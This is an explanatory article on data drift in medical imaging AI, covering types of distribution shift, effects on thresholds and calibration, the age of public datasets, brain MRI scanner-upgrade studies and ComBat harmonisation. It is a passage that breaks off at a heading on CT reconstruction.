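# Data drift in medical imaging and the reliability of AI models trained on fixed datasets

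## How medical images change over time, and the kinds of drift

Data drift is a change over time in the data that a deployed AI model receives, compared with the data its developers used to train or validate it. In medical imaging, the data include X-rays, mammograms, and CT and MRI scans. These images can change when hospitals replace scanners, manufacturers release new software, technicians adopt new protocols, or patients arrive with diseases that did not exist when the developers gathered their data. A typical imaging model does not adapt to these changes because its weights, the numbers that turn an image into a prediction, stay fixed after training until somebody updates them.

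Change can enter a chest CT at several stages. An X-ray tube circles the patient while a detector records how much of the beam gets through from each angle. Reconstruction software turns those measurements into cross-sectional images, and its settings determine how sharp or smooth they look. The hospital archive stores the images, sometimes after converting them to another file format. A small program then resizes and rescales them for the model, which produces a score, such as 0.7 for lung cancer. A new detector, a lower radiation dose, a new reconstruction algorithm or a new archive can each alter the pixels even when the patient's lungs are the same. The mix of patients can also change, and the medical rule for what counts as a positive scan can change without any change to the pixels.

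*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) uses z for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and x for the image. The image, which is all a model receives, is an imperfect measurement of the anatomy and depends on the machine.

The way an image file is saved can be enough to cause errors in a model's output. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) shows one retinal scan exported as one file type, as another through a converter, and in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The pixels differed slightly. A model that outlines the layers of the eye, trained on files exported in one particular way, got the first version right, broke the retina into disconnected pieces on the second, and failed on the third to trace a membrane that had become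 hard to make out. An error rate can't be estimated from one scan, but the usual rival explanations are ruled out because the patient, the scanner and the moment were identical.

### What can change: p(x), p(y) and p(y|x)

Let x be the image and y the correct answer, for instance "cancer" or "no cancer". Then p(x) describes how often each kind of image turns up, p(y) how common the disease is among the people scanned, and p(y|x) how likely the disease is given a particular image. A diagnostic model is an estimate of p(y|x). The three fit together in one identity:

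p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, define data drift as any change in this joint distribution over time. By their account, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, use the term only for changes in the inputs. This narrower definition suits their subject, which is detectors that raise an alarm when incoming images stop resembling earlier ones.

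Acquisition shift is a change in how images are made while the patients stay the same, and it alters p(x). Castro and colleagues imagine a model that learns to outline brain tumours on images from a 3-tesla research MRI scanner and is then used in clinics with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines (tesla is a unit of magnetic field strength). The same kinds of tumour look different on the clinical scans. If the patients also differ, for example by being younger, that is a separate change they call population shift. Population shift is easier to handle because a well-fitted model stays valid as long as its training scans covered patients like the new ones, though nothing guarantees how it will behave on patients unlike any it was trained on.

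Prevalence shift is a change in how common a disease is, p(y), while its appearance in images, p(x|y), stays the same. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a consensus paper from a working group of the UK medicines regulator, describes an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Many countries suspended cancer screening, and when it resumed, the prevalence of detected cancers rose sharply. As in most real cases, prevalence was not the only thing that changed. Studies also found more cancers at an advanced stage, so the typical cancer on a scan was different too.

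Concept drift is a change in the relation between image and correct answer, p(y|x). Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of hazy patches on a chest X-ray, called ground-glass opacity, which a reader might have attributed to bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and to COVID-19 pneumonia later. Concept drift can also occur without a new disease. The National Lung Screening Trial, which offered American smokers and former smokers three yearly rounds of screening, counted any uncalcified nodule of 4 millimetres or more on CT as a positive result. In the third round, its protocol let radiologists reclassify an abnormality as minor if it had stayed stable across all three rounds. Positive CT results fell from 27.9% in the second round to 16.8% in the third, which the trial's investigators attributed to the new rule. A model trained on the early rounds would keep flagging those stable nodules,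 which would count as errors under the later labels. It could not learn the new rule from the latest scan alone, because the rule depends on the earlier ones.

If a disease becomes rarer but looks the same as before, the identity above implies that p(y|x) also falls, so the same shadow on the lung is now less likely to be cancer. A change in p(y|x) alone therefore does not distinguish concept drift from prevalence shift. The difference is whether the disease, as doctors now define it, still looks the way it did.

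*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanner differences as a common source of covariate shift, in which p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same, and Dombrowski and colleagues classify acquisition shift the same way. This is correct only if a given image still indicates the same probability of disease after the scanner changes. If an update brightens every mammogram, for example, a level of brightness that used to indicate dense tissue now indicates ordinary tissue, so the probability of disease for an image of that brightness changes. Castro and colleagues avoid this problem by defining acquisition shift as a change in p(x|z), the distribution of images given the anatomy, without assuming anything about the other distributions.

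Castro and colleagues also suggest a test for where a label comes from, which is to ask whether it would change if somebody digitally edited the image first. A tumour outline that a radiologist draws by hand would change, but a biopsy result would not, since the tissue was cancerous before anybody took the picture. When a biopsy-confirmed disease becomes more or less common and the new rate is known, developers can correct for the change with arithmetic. When the people drawing the outlines adopt a different policy, however, they see no clear fix other than recalibrating the labels or redoing part of the annotation.

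### Scores, thresholds and who gets flagged

An imaging model usually produces a score for each scan, and the hospital or the manufacturer picks a decision threshold, the score above which the model flags a case. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold, because lowering it catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

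Rotalinti and colleagues point out that a model can keep ranking patients correctly while the proportion above a treatment threshold changes substantially. Suppose a model gives four healthy patients scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and four ill patients scores of 0.35, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. The ill patient has the higher score in fifteen of the sixteen possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so the AUROC is 0.94. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags three of the four ill patients and no healthy ones, for a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 100%. If a scanner update then adds 0.25 to every score, the order of the patients and the AUROC stay the same, but two of the healthy patients are now above the threshold. Sensitivity rises to 100%, but specificity falls to 50%, and the clinic has to follow up healthy people. A study that reports only AUROC can therefore miss a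 failure that the clinic would soon notice.

A change in prevalence can alter the probability that a flagged patient has the disease, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1,000 people come for a scan.

At a prevalence of 10%, 100 of 1,000 people are ill, and the model flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 900 healthy people, another 90. Half of the 180 people it flags are ill.

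At a prevalence of 2%, 20 of 1,000 people are ill, and the model flags 18 of them. It also wrongly flags 98 of the 980 healthy people, so 18 of the 116 people flagged, or about 16%, are ill.

In this example, when prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, the share of flagged patients who are ill, called the positive predictive value, drops from half to roughly one in six, even though neither the model nor the appearance of the disease in images has changed. If prevalence instead rises from 2% to 10%, a flag is more likely to be correct, but the number of ill people the model misses rises from 2 to 10 per thousand patients.

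A model is calibrated if its scores match how often patients have the disease, so that one in five patients given a 20% risk is ill. A change in prevalence makes the scores inaccurate, but Bayes' rule can correct them if the disease still looks the same. The corrected odds are the model's odds multiplied by the new odds of disease in the population and divided by the old ones. If prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, the model's odds are multiplied by (0.02/0.98) ÷ (0.10/0.90), or about 0.18. A patient the model rated at 50%, which is odds of one to one, now has odds of 0.18 to one, a probability of about 16%. The calculation requires the current prevalence, which a hospital may not know until it has results from biopsies and follow-up visits.

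### Foundation models and frozen encoders

Until recently, developers usually trained an imaging model for one task, on scans that experts had labelled for that task. A foundation model is a large model that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. One example is RETFound, a model for eye images, which Ong and colleagues praise for the open release of its weights. Much of the pretraining of foundation models is self-supervised, meaning it uses images without diagnoses. One common method makes two altered copies of an image and trains the model to represent both in nearly the same way. A vision-language model learns from images together with text, typically scans with their radiology reports. Prima, a vision-language model for brain MRI, was trained on UM220K, a collection of scans and reports spanning two decades.

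Such a model has an encoder that turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. Developers with a new task can adjust the whole model, or they can freeze the encoder, leaving its pretrained weights unchanged, and train only a small classifier on the embeddings. Sometimes the second approach is the only option. Dombrowski and colleagues describe an analysis of a chest X-ray foundation model whose weights were not public, so the analysts could train only the part that came after it. They found statistically significant differences between groups of patients by sex and race in 10 of 12 comparisons of the resulting features. The features may well differ by scanner too, though that analysis did not test it.

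Foundation models should arguably cope better with drift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* holds that self-supervised pretraining makes a model's representations less sensitive to changes in p(x), because the model learns encodings that stay the same when the image varies. Pretraining can teach a model to ignore the kinds of change its developers simulated or its data happened to include, but there is no guarantee for kinds missing from training, a warning that Castro and colleagues also give about population shift. A stable embedding also doesn't help with concept drift. If doctors change the label they give a hazy patch, an encoder that represents the patch identically on every scanner still needs a new classifier.

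### How old the training scans are

Much research on chest X-rays, lung CT and brain MRI draws on a small number of public collections, and some are older than their current use suggests. The chest X-ray dates below come from the papers that introduced the collections: *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017), *CheXpert* (2019), *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019), and *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019). Researchers later extended ChestX-ray8 from eight disease labels to fourteen, and it is better known as ChestX-ray14. For brain MRI, *Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS)* (Marcus, Wang and colleagues, 2007) describes the first OASIS release, and *The Knight Alzheimer Research Imaging (KARI) dataset* gives the dates of the third.

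| Collection | Contents | Source of the scans | Years of the scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray8, later ChestX-ray14 | 108,948 chest X-rays at first release | US National Institutes of Health | 1992 to 2015 |
| CheXpert | 224,316 chest X-rays | Stanford Hospital | October 2002 to July 2017 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center | 2011 to 2016 |
| PadChest | More than 160,000 chest X-rays | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, Spain | 2009 to 2017 |
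| National Lung Screening Trial | About 75,000 low-dose chest CT screens | 33 US medical centres | August 2002 to September 2007 |
| OASIS-1 | Brain MRI of 416 people | Washington University, one 1.5-tesla scanner model | Not stated; published 2007 |
| OASIS-3 | 2,842 brain MRI sessions from 1,378 people | Washington University | 2005 to 2020 |

The four X-ray collections contain no images from after 2017, and so no cases of COVID-19. The lung trial's newest CT scans are nineteen years old. Its protocol accepted any multidetector scanner with at least four channels, a low minimum by present standards, and kept the average dose to about 1.5 millisieverts, compared with about 8 for an ordinary diagnostic chest CT at the time.

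ChestX-ray14 covers more than two decades, but if researchers split its images into training and test sets at random, both sets contain the same mixture of old and new images. The test score then averages over the whole period and doesn't show how performance changes over time. Splitting the images by date would be more informative, where dates exist. Marcus and colleagues blanked the date field in the OASIS-1 files to protect participants' privacy, which is sensible but prevents such a split.

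The labels can drift as well. The archives came with radiologists' reports, and teams used text-processing software to extract diagnoses from them. Bustos and colleagues had physicians label 27,593 reports by hand, all from 2014 to 2017, and used those to train a program that labelled the rest, back to 2009. They also note that the format of the reports' content varied widely over the years. An apparent change in how often a finding occurs at that hospital could therefore come from the patients, from the radiologists' writing habits, or from labelling errors on reports older than any the program was trained on.

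### Differences between hospitals and change at one hospital

Researchers usually test robustness in medical imaging by training a model at one hospital and trying it at another. Ong and colleagues distinguish temporal drift, which comes from changes over time, from setting drift, which arises when a model is used somewhere other than where its training data came from. The notation above represents both as one distribution replacing another, but they are quite different as evidence.

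Many things change at once between hospitals, as *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) shows in describing its test datasets. Between CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, the hospital, imaging technology and patient population all change, and the paper lists the factors behind any difference in clinical behaviour as unknown. Its skin-disease test goes from US clinics, where staff used consumer digital cameras, to a tele-dermatology service in Australia and New Zealand, where even the season differs. If a model does worse in the second place, the drop is real, but the comparison can't show how much of it a scanner upgrade alone would have caused. The two X-ray collections also cover different periods, so changes over time already contribute an unknown amount to the difference between them.

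Change over time at a single hospital tends to be narrower than the differences between hospitals. The day after a software update, patients still come from the same neighbourhoods, the same radiologists read the scans, and the rules for a positive result are the same. A drop in a model's performance between hospitals could therefore overstate the effect of the update, or understate it if both hospitals used similar software when they collected their images. Testing a model on a second hospital's archive also doesn't show how fast drift happens. Rotalinti and colleagues distinguish gradual drift, which may take five to ten years, from abrupt drift, which appears within days or weeks, and they regard the speed as a clue to the cause and a guide to how urgently someone has to act.

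Comparisons between hospitals still help predict how a model will perform over time, because some of the causes of drift are physically the same. If a model fails on images from one manufacturer's scanner at another hospital, it will probably have trouble when its own hospital buys that scanner. A model that performs well at ten varied hospitals has probably been tested on many of the scanner types its own hospital will install next. But those tests cannot cover anything that did not exist at the time, such as a new disease or an unreleased reconstruction algorithm.

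To get direct evidence of how drift affects a model, researchers keep its weights fixed and compare its performance at one hospital before and after a change with a known date, using the same rule to determine the correct answers in both periods. To isolate the scanner's effect, they can also image the same people on the old and new machines within a short time. Any difference in the model's output must then come from the equipment or from ordinary variation between two scans of the same person.

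## Brain MRI before and after a scanner upgrade

Brain MRI provides some of the most direct evidence of how new equipment changes an image, because several research groups have scanned the same people on an old and a new machine within a few months, too short a time for a healthy adult's brain to change much. These groups mostly wanted to protect long-running studies of ageing and disease. They used standard software to outline brain structures and calculate their volumes, and none of them tested a diagnostic AI model. Their results show how much a model's inputs can change, but any effect on its output has to be inferred.

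### What has changed in the scanners

An MRI scanner's magnet aligns hydrogen nuclei in the body, mostly those in water. Radio pulses tip the nuclei out of alignment, and receiver coils around the head pick up the signal the nuclei emit as they recover. Tissues recover at different rates, so the timing of the pulses determines which tissues look bright. In a T1-weighted scan, the usual kind for measuring brain volume, white matter is bright, grey matter is darker and fluid is nearly black.

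Potvin, Khademi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measurement Variability Following MRI System Upgrade* that MRI brightness has no absolute scale. Two scanners can therefore give different values for the same tissue. Software alone can also change the values. Raoul, Benedyk and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Factors Affecting Quality in Structural Magnetic Resonance Images*, cite an earlier study of 64 people in which a software update raised pixel values fivefold.

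The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) has scanned older volunteers at dozens of North American sites since the mid-2000s and has kept a good record of how the technology changed. The table draws on *Overview of ADNI MRI* (Jack, Arani and colleagues, 2024) and ADNI's *Tabular MR data*.

| Phase | Years | Field strength | Main features of the scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI 1 | 2004 to 2009 | 1.5 tesla; about a quarter of participants also at 3 tesla | Two identical T1-weighted scans in a row, then a scan of a calibration object |
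| ADNI GO and ADNI 2 | 2009 to 2016 | 3 tesla for new participants | Standard and accelerated T1-weighted scans; 2D FLAIR |
| ADNI 3 | 2016 to 2023 | 3 tesla | Accelerated T1-weighted scans; 3D FLAIR |
| ADNI 4 | From 2023 | 3 tesla | Ultra-fast scans added where the scanner supports them |

A 3-tesla scanner has about twice the signal-to-noise ratio of a 1.5-tesla one, so fine detail is easier to distinguish from random noise. The stronger field also slows the recovery of the nuclei by an amount that differs between tissues, so the same pulse timings give a different contrast between grey and white matter. Hospitals usually change the timings when they change the magnet. Radio waves also spread less evenly through the head at 3 tesla, so one part of the brain can look brighter than another.

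Receiver coils have gone from 12 channels, each a small antenna, to 32 or 64. More channels pick up more signal, but the gain depends on how close a part of the brain is to the coil. A new coil can therefore improve the image in one region and barely change it in another.

Older sequences often imaged the brain as separate slices several millimetres thick, whereas a 3D sequence images the whole volume at once in small cubes (voxels). This matters for FLAIR, a type of scan that darkens fluid so that damaged white matter stands out as bright patches, because a small patch in a thick slice blends with the healthy tissue above and below it. ADNI 3 moved FLAIR from 2D to 3D, which sharpened the images and changed their contrast. ADNI decided it had to modernise the protocol even if some scans were no longer comparable with those from ADNI 2.

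Scanners locate each signal by adding magnetic gradients, which are not perfectly uniform and so warp the image. According to *MAGNIMS consensus recommendations on the use of brain and spinal cord atrophy* (Sastre-Garriga, Pareto and colleagues, 2020), small shifts in the position of a patient's head along the scanner can noticeably change the measured brain volume. Newer machines correct the warping in three dimensions before they save the image. In the early ADNI phases, the correction varied with the manufacturer, model and software version, and ADNI advises care with files taken directly from those scanners. A developer who trains a model on these raw files mixes warped and corrected images without any visible sign of it.

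Accelerated scanning collects only part of the data and calculates the rest. Parallel imaging fills the gaps using the slight differences in how each coil channel views the head. Compressed sensing collects even less data and reconstructs the simplest image consistent with the measurements. Jack and colleagues report that the newest methods cut scans from seven or eight minutes to about two, with no noticeable drop in quality.

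Deep-learning reconstruction uses a neural network trained on complete scans to fill the gaps. Related networks improve an image after the scanner has produced it. *Deep learning enhances fast brain MRI* describes a 2026 evaluation of one, NeuroMix-DL, on paired fast and conventional scans of 350 patients. The enhanced images had fewer errors and better quality scores, although some artefacts remained. With such methods, the fine texture of an image depends partly on the network's training data. A manufacturer that retrains its network could therefore cause an acquisition shift for every diagnostic model downstream, even if the magnet and coils stay the same.

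### The same people on old and new scanners

Potvin and colleagues studied three Montreal sites that each upgraded a Siemens Trio scanner to a Prisma. Both are 3-tesla machines, but the upgrade replaced the coils, the reconstruction hardware and the parts that send and receive the radio signal. The researchers scanned three healthy men in their forties before and after the upgrade, 86 to 150 days apart. Of the 28 scans, 18 were of one man, so the study provides little evidence of how the effect varies between people.

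After the upgrade, the contrast-to-noise ratio between grey and white matter in the cortex rose by 30%. Many cortical regions, mainly frontal ones, appeared to grow by 1.9% to 6.4%, and some deeper structures by up to 8.5%. Repeated scans on the same machine agreed well, so random variation is unlikely to explain these increases. The software finds the edge of the cortex by looking for a change in brightness, so a change in contrast can move the edge. Cortical volume and contrast had a correlation of 0.62.

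The measured volume of the bright patches on FLAIR fell far more. Potvin and colleagues estimated a 68% drop with their statistical model, while the raw averages before and after the upgrade imply about 45%. Doctors read these patches as a sign of disease in the brain's small blood vessels, so a model that graded the disease by patch volume would show a large improvement in three healthy men by either estimate.

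In a larger comparison in Leipzig, *Estimating the effect of a scanner upgrade on measures of grey matter*, Medawar, Thieleking and colleagues (2021) scanned 116 healthy adults on a Siemens Verio and then, about eight weeks later on average, on the newer Siemens Skyra. They wanted to estimate the effect of upgrading a Verio to a Skyra, but they used two separate machines, so their results include any quirks of the individual magnets as well as the difference between models.

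Measurements from the older Verio and the newer Skyra typically differed by 2% to 4%. The difference was statistically significant in 67% of 64 cortical regions for thickness and in over 90% for area and volume. The cortex measured thicker on the Skyra in medial frontal and central regions and thinner in parts of the occipital and temporal lobes, so no single scaling factor could remove the differences. Correcting both sets of images for gradient distortion reduced them only slightly. The Verio had better contrast between grey and white matter, whereas in Montreal the newer scanner did.

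Medawar and colleagues nevertheless found excellent reliability, with an intraclass correlation above 0.8 in every region. This statistic is the share of all the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences between people:

ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance from scanner bias + variance from random error)

If the size of a brain structure varies between people with a standard deviation of 10%, the variance is 100. A 2% difference between two scanners adds a variance of 2, and random error might add 1. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is then 100/103, or about 0.97. People rank in nearly the same order of size on both scanners, but the 2% bias could be larger than the change in one person's brain over a year.

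The shift was larger when the University Hospital Basel replaced a 1.5-tesla Siemens Avanto with a 3-tesla Skyra. Sinnecker, Schädelin and colleagues (2022), in *Brain atrophy measurement over a MRI scanner change in multiple sclerosis*, scanned 20 patients and 26 healthy people on both scanners, about three and a half months apart. The healthy people appeared to lose 3.4% of their brain volume and the patients 4.1%. Sastre-Garriga and colleagues, a European panel on MRI in multiple sclerosis, cite a loss of 0.4% a year as a proposed cut-off for abnormal shrinkage. The healthy people's apparent loss between the two scans was more than eight times that annual cut-off.

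Sinnecker and colleagues corrected the patients' results by adding 3.4 points, the average shift in the healthy group, which reduced the patients' loss to 0.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. This works for the group's average, but the spread is twice the yearly cut-off, so doctors can't tell from the corrected number whether a particular patient is losing tissue abnormally fast. Some of that spread is probably biological, since Sastre-Garriga and colleagues report that thirst and rehydration can change measured brain volume by more than half a percent. The correction also assumes that the healthy brains did not change, and the researchers could not check this because the hospital had removed the old scanner.

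*Reproducibility of Structural, Resting-State BOLD and DTI Data between Identical Scanners* describes two earlier studies of an upgrade from a Siemens Sonata to an Avanto, both 1.5-tesla scanners, that replaced the magnet, gradients and software. The studies found that pooling scans from before and after the upgrade did not make measurements less reproducible.

ADNI data let researchers compare several scanner changes at once. In *Estimating and accounting for the effect of MRI scanner changes*, Lee, Nakamura and colleagues (2019) analysed 237 participants whose 1.5-tesla scanner changed during up to eight years of follow-up. Their model gave each person a steady rate of shrinkage plus a jump when the scanner changed. Repeated visits before and after the change make it possible to separate the jump from the steady shrinkage, which is impossible with only one visit on each side.

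The estimated jumps ranged from 0.02% to 1.81% of brain volume. Moving from a Philips Intera to a Siemens Avanto produced the largest jump and made the loss look greater than it was, while upgrades within one manufacturer's range produced jumps of 0.4% or less. Switching the T1-weighted sequence on GE scanners shifted the results by 1.63%, about as much as a change of manufacturer. Among participants who kept the same scanner, those with Alzheimer's disease lost 1.69% of brain volume a year and cognitively normal people lost 0.67%. The move from Philips to Siemens would therefore look like an extra year of Alzheimer's disease, or nearly three extra years of normal ageing. Across the whole group, ignoring the scanner changes had a modest effect, raising the estimated rate of loss from 1.15% to 1.24% a year.

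### A cerebellum that appeared to grow

Friedreich ataxia is an inherited disease that damages the spinal cord and the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. Adanyeguh, Joers and colleagues (2023), in *Brain MRI detects early-stage alterations and disease progression in Friedreich ataxia*, followed 28 patients at the University of Minnesota for up to three years. Partway through, the university upgraded its Trio scanner to a Prisma and replaced a 32-channel head coil with a 64-channel head and neck coil.

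When both scans in a pair came from the same scanner, the cerebellum shrank by an average of 0.7% a year. When the first came from the Trio and the second from the Prisma, it appeared to grow by 1.3% a year. The researchers think the likely cause is the new coil, which picks up more signal from the lower part of the brain. The 2.0-point difference equals nearly three years of real shrinkage (2.0 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.9).

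Take a patient whose cerebellum measures 100 units on the Trio and shrinks by 0.7% a year, with the upgrade in the first year.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real volume | 100 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 97.9 |
| Measured volume | 100 | 101.3 | 100.6 | 99.9 |

A model that compares each scan with the first would report growth after one year and almost no loss after three. A doctor might conclude that the disease had stopped, or that a new drug was working. Suppose that in a drug trial, 60% of the treated patients but 20% of the untreated ones had their first scan on the Trio and their second on the Prisma. A drug with no effect would then appear to prevent the loss of 0.8 points of cerebellar volume, more than patients actually lose in a year. With other equipment, the error could go in the opposite direction, as it did in Basel, and make a stable patient seem to be getting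 rapidly worse.

A model that reads one scan at a time is less affected by the shift. Among the healthy controls in Minnesota, cerebellum volume relative to head size had a standard deviation of almost 10%, so a shift of 2 points barely changes how a person compares with the others. But the patients' cerebellums were on average only 2.2% smaller than the controls'. If a hospital had scanned its patients on the Prisma and its controls on the Trio, the shift would have hidden most of the difference.

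Adanyeguh and colleagues had also scanned five healthy volunteers before and after the upgrade. Most measurements looked stable, but they caution that such a small group could not reveal very small differences. For the analysis over time, they kept only the scans from whichever machine had scanned each patient more often. If a patient had two scans on each machine, they kept all four and averaged the rates of change on the Trio and the Prisma. This avoids the artefact but discards some data. A hospital using a model in daily care cannot do the same, because a patient who comes in just after an upgrade needs a result from that visit.

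### Harmonisation with ComBat

Harmonisation is statistical or image processing that removes differences between scanners. The most widely used method, ComBat, came from genetics, where laboratories had a similar problem with batches of samples. Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu (2026), in *Spatially-Informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction*, set out its model, which for one measurement in one person is:

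y = α + xβ + γ + δε

Here y is the measurement, such as the volume of the cerebellum, and α is its overall average. The term xβ covers the effects of the person's characteristics, such as age, sex and diagnosis. The additive scanner effect, γ, raises or lowers every reading from a scanner, and the multiplicative effect, δ, widens or narrows the spread of readings. The remaining term, ε, is individual variation. Each scanner has its own γ and δ for each measurement.

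The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the average and the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from all the scans together, which gives an expected value for each person.
2. For each scanner and measurement, calculate how far the readings sit above or below the expected values and how widely they spread.
3. Pull these estimates towards the scanner's average effect across all measurements. Statisticians call this shrinkage.
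4. Subtract the expected value and γ from each reading, divide the remainder by δ, and add the expected value back.

Suppose the expected volume of a person's cerebellum is 120 millilitres and the measured volume is 128.4. If γ is 2.4 millilitres and δ is 1.2, subtracting 120 and 2.4 from the measured volume leaves 6.0, and dividing by 1.2 gives 5.0. Adding this to 120 gives a harmonised volume of 125 millilitres, which is 5 millilitres above the expected volume instead of 8.4.

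Shrinkage protects against bad estimates from scanners with few scans. Suppose a scanner appears to enlarge the cerebellum by 4%, while its average effect on all structures is 2%. If the evidence comes from five people, ComBat might estimate 3%, because a few unusual brains could easily account for the difference. With a hundred people, the estimate would stay close to 4%. The amount of shrinkage depends on the number of scans, the noise and how much the scanner's effects vary from one structure to another.

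Reinhardt and colleagues applied ComBat to maps of cortical thickness from 2,108 ADNI scans at 58 sites. Before harmonisation, average thickness differed significantly between scanners in 92% of voxels, even after they allowed for age, sex, diagnosis and a genetic risk factor. Afterwards, the figure was less than 0.5%. They also developed Tensor-ComBat, a version that uses each voxel's position in the brain, whereas ordinary ComBat treats voxels as interchangeable. Tensor-ComBat brought the scanners' average images slightly closer together and improved predictions of age and Alzheimer's diagnosis.

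### When ComBat fails

ComBat can separate the effect of the scanner from the effect of the disease only if both scanners have imaged both patients and healthy people. Suppose a brain structure measures 100 in healthy people, the disease reduces it by 5, and scanner B adds 2 to every reading while scanner A is accurate. If scanner A imaged only healthy people and scanner B only patients, the averages are 100 and 97. The 3-point gap could come from the disease, the scanner or both, and no calculation on these data can determine how much each contributed.

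A partial overlap can also lead to a wrong correction. Suppose 80% of the people on scanner A are healthy and 80% of those on scanner B are ill. The averages are 99 and 98, so scanner B seems to read 1 point too low when it reads 2 points too high. If the analyst leaves diagnosis out of the model, ComBat raises scanner B's readings by about 1 point relative to scanner A's, and the error between the scanners grows from 2 points to 3. Including diagnosis fixes this because ComBat then compares ill people with ill people and healthy people with healthy people.

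Research archives record each patient's diagnosis, but a clinic uses a diagnostic model when the diagnosis is not yet known. A hospital that harmonises new scans without diagnoses has to assume that the mix of patients stayed the same when the scanner changed. This assumption is often false, for example when the hospital puts its new scanner in a memory clinic. The same confounding of scanner and patient mix can undermine attempts to remove scanner effects from a foundation model's embeddings.

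Medawar and colleagues warn that if a study has only two visits, and every participant has the first scan before an upgrade and the second after it, the effect of the upgrade can't be separated from the effect of time. A method that removes the whole difference between the visits also removes the real brain shrinkage. Scanning healthy volunteers on both machines within a short time can separate the two effects, if the hospital arranges it before the old scanner is taken away.

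ComBat also needs enough scans from the new machine to estimate that machine's effects, and none exist on the first day after an upgrade. Neuroharmony, a machine-learning method, estimates the correction from measures of image quality instead, so in principle it can handle a scanner it has never seen. AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm harmonizes brain MRI data from different scanners* reports a test of an extended version on 20,864 people and 43 scanners. Agreement between scanners rose from 0.70 with the original version to 0.75, still well short of a perfect score of 1.

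The model is also limited because it applies only one shift and one stretch to each measurement. Potvin and colleagues found highly non-linear effects and considered a correction factor hazardous for that reason. The model usually corrects numbers extracted from images, such as volumes, so it does not directly help a neural network that takes the image itself as input. Researchers are testing generative networks that redraw a scan in the style of another machine, but these could remove a small lesion or add one that isn't there. Jack and colleagues see no consensus on the best method and acknowledge that, for some measurements, it may be best not to harmonise.

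### Scanner generation, scan date and image quality

Reinhardt and colleagues also asked which scanners differed most from the rest, focusing on the cerebellum, where 36% of pairs of scanners differed significantly, compared with about 11% in the inferior temporal gyrus, the next most affected region. They measured each scanner's deviation as the share of its comparisons with other scanners that were significant. Among Siemens machines, the newer generation deviated less than the older one, but they found no significant difference between generations for GE or Philips. Scanners that sites used later in the study also tended to deviate less, though this was an impression from the plotted data.

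This comparison is between sites with one scanner each and does not follow any scanner through an upgrade. Scanners with more scans also deviated more, possibly because larger samples make small differences easier to detect, which could distort the comparison by date. Reinhardt and colleagues' versions of the method for repeated visits performed worse than the simpler ones, perhaps because each person had at most three visits. A hospital tracking patients across an upgrade would have data from repeated visits.

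Image quality has not improved steadily over time either. In ADNI, trained analysts passed 97% of T1-weighted scans in the first phase and 98% in the next two, although the field strength doubled after the first phase. The pass rate for detailed hippocampal scans rose from 68% to 96% between ADNI 2 and ADNI 3, while the rate for blood-flow scans fell from 88% to 80%. The analysts check for blurring, artefacts and similar faults, so a sharp image from a new scanner passes even if the cerebellum looks 2% larger in it.

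Raoul and colleagues examined 2,779 T1-weighted scans from two scanners at one institute in Mannheim, Germany, which ran software versions introduced in 2009, 2011, 2018 and 2022. They rated each scan with an automatic score that combines noise, uneven brightness and resolution. The 2011 software scored worse than the 2009 version, although they had expected the most recent updates to score best. The institute often changed hardware, software and protocol together, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

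*The Dallas Lifespan Brain Study* measured the contrast between grey and white matter in 179 people over three rounds of scanning. The contrast dropped in the second round and had mostly recovered by the third. Ageing can also reduce this contrast, and although the analysis adjusted for age, everyone aged between the same rounds. *The Amsterdam Open MRI Collection* contains three datasets that appear to improve from the oldest to the newest, which the paper attributes to better hardware.

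Hospitals can limit the drift by keeping equipment and settings stable. *Predicting Clinical Scores from Magnetic Resonance Scans in Alzheimer's Disease* used scans that the Mayo Clinic had collected over about ten years on 14 scanners. All were the same 1.5-tesla GE model with the same main coils, and staff checked them daily with a calibration object. Software updates came at different times, but the study found no significant sign that the scanner or an update altered the measured effect of Alzheimer's disease. *The Canadian Dementia Imaging Protocol* reports that across 86 scans of one person on various machines, measured brain volume varied less when the settings stayed close to an agreed protocol.

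Few hospitals can keep the same hardware for a decade. ADNI's *MRI Scanner Protocols* advises researchers to assume that one person's scans are not comparable before and after a change of scanner or a major hardware change, such as a new head coil. Scans from before and after a software update may be comparable, but ADNI cautions that this could turn out to be false for some updates.

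## CT reconstruction settings and lung nodule detection

CT ought to be less prone to scanner drift than MRI because CT brightness, unlike MRI brightness, has an absolute scale. The same tissue should have roughly the same value on any well-calibrated scanner. CT also allows cleaner experiments, because a hospital can compute several images from one set of raw measurements, so researchers can change a reconstruction setting without scanning the patient again.

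### From raw measurements to an image

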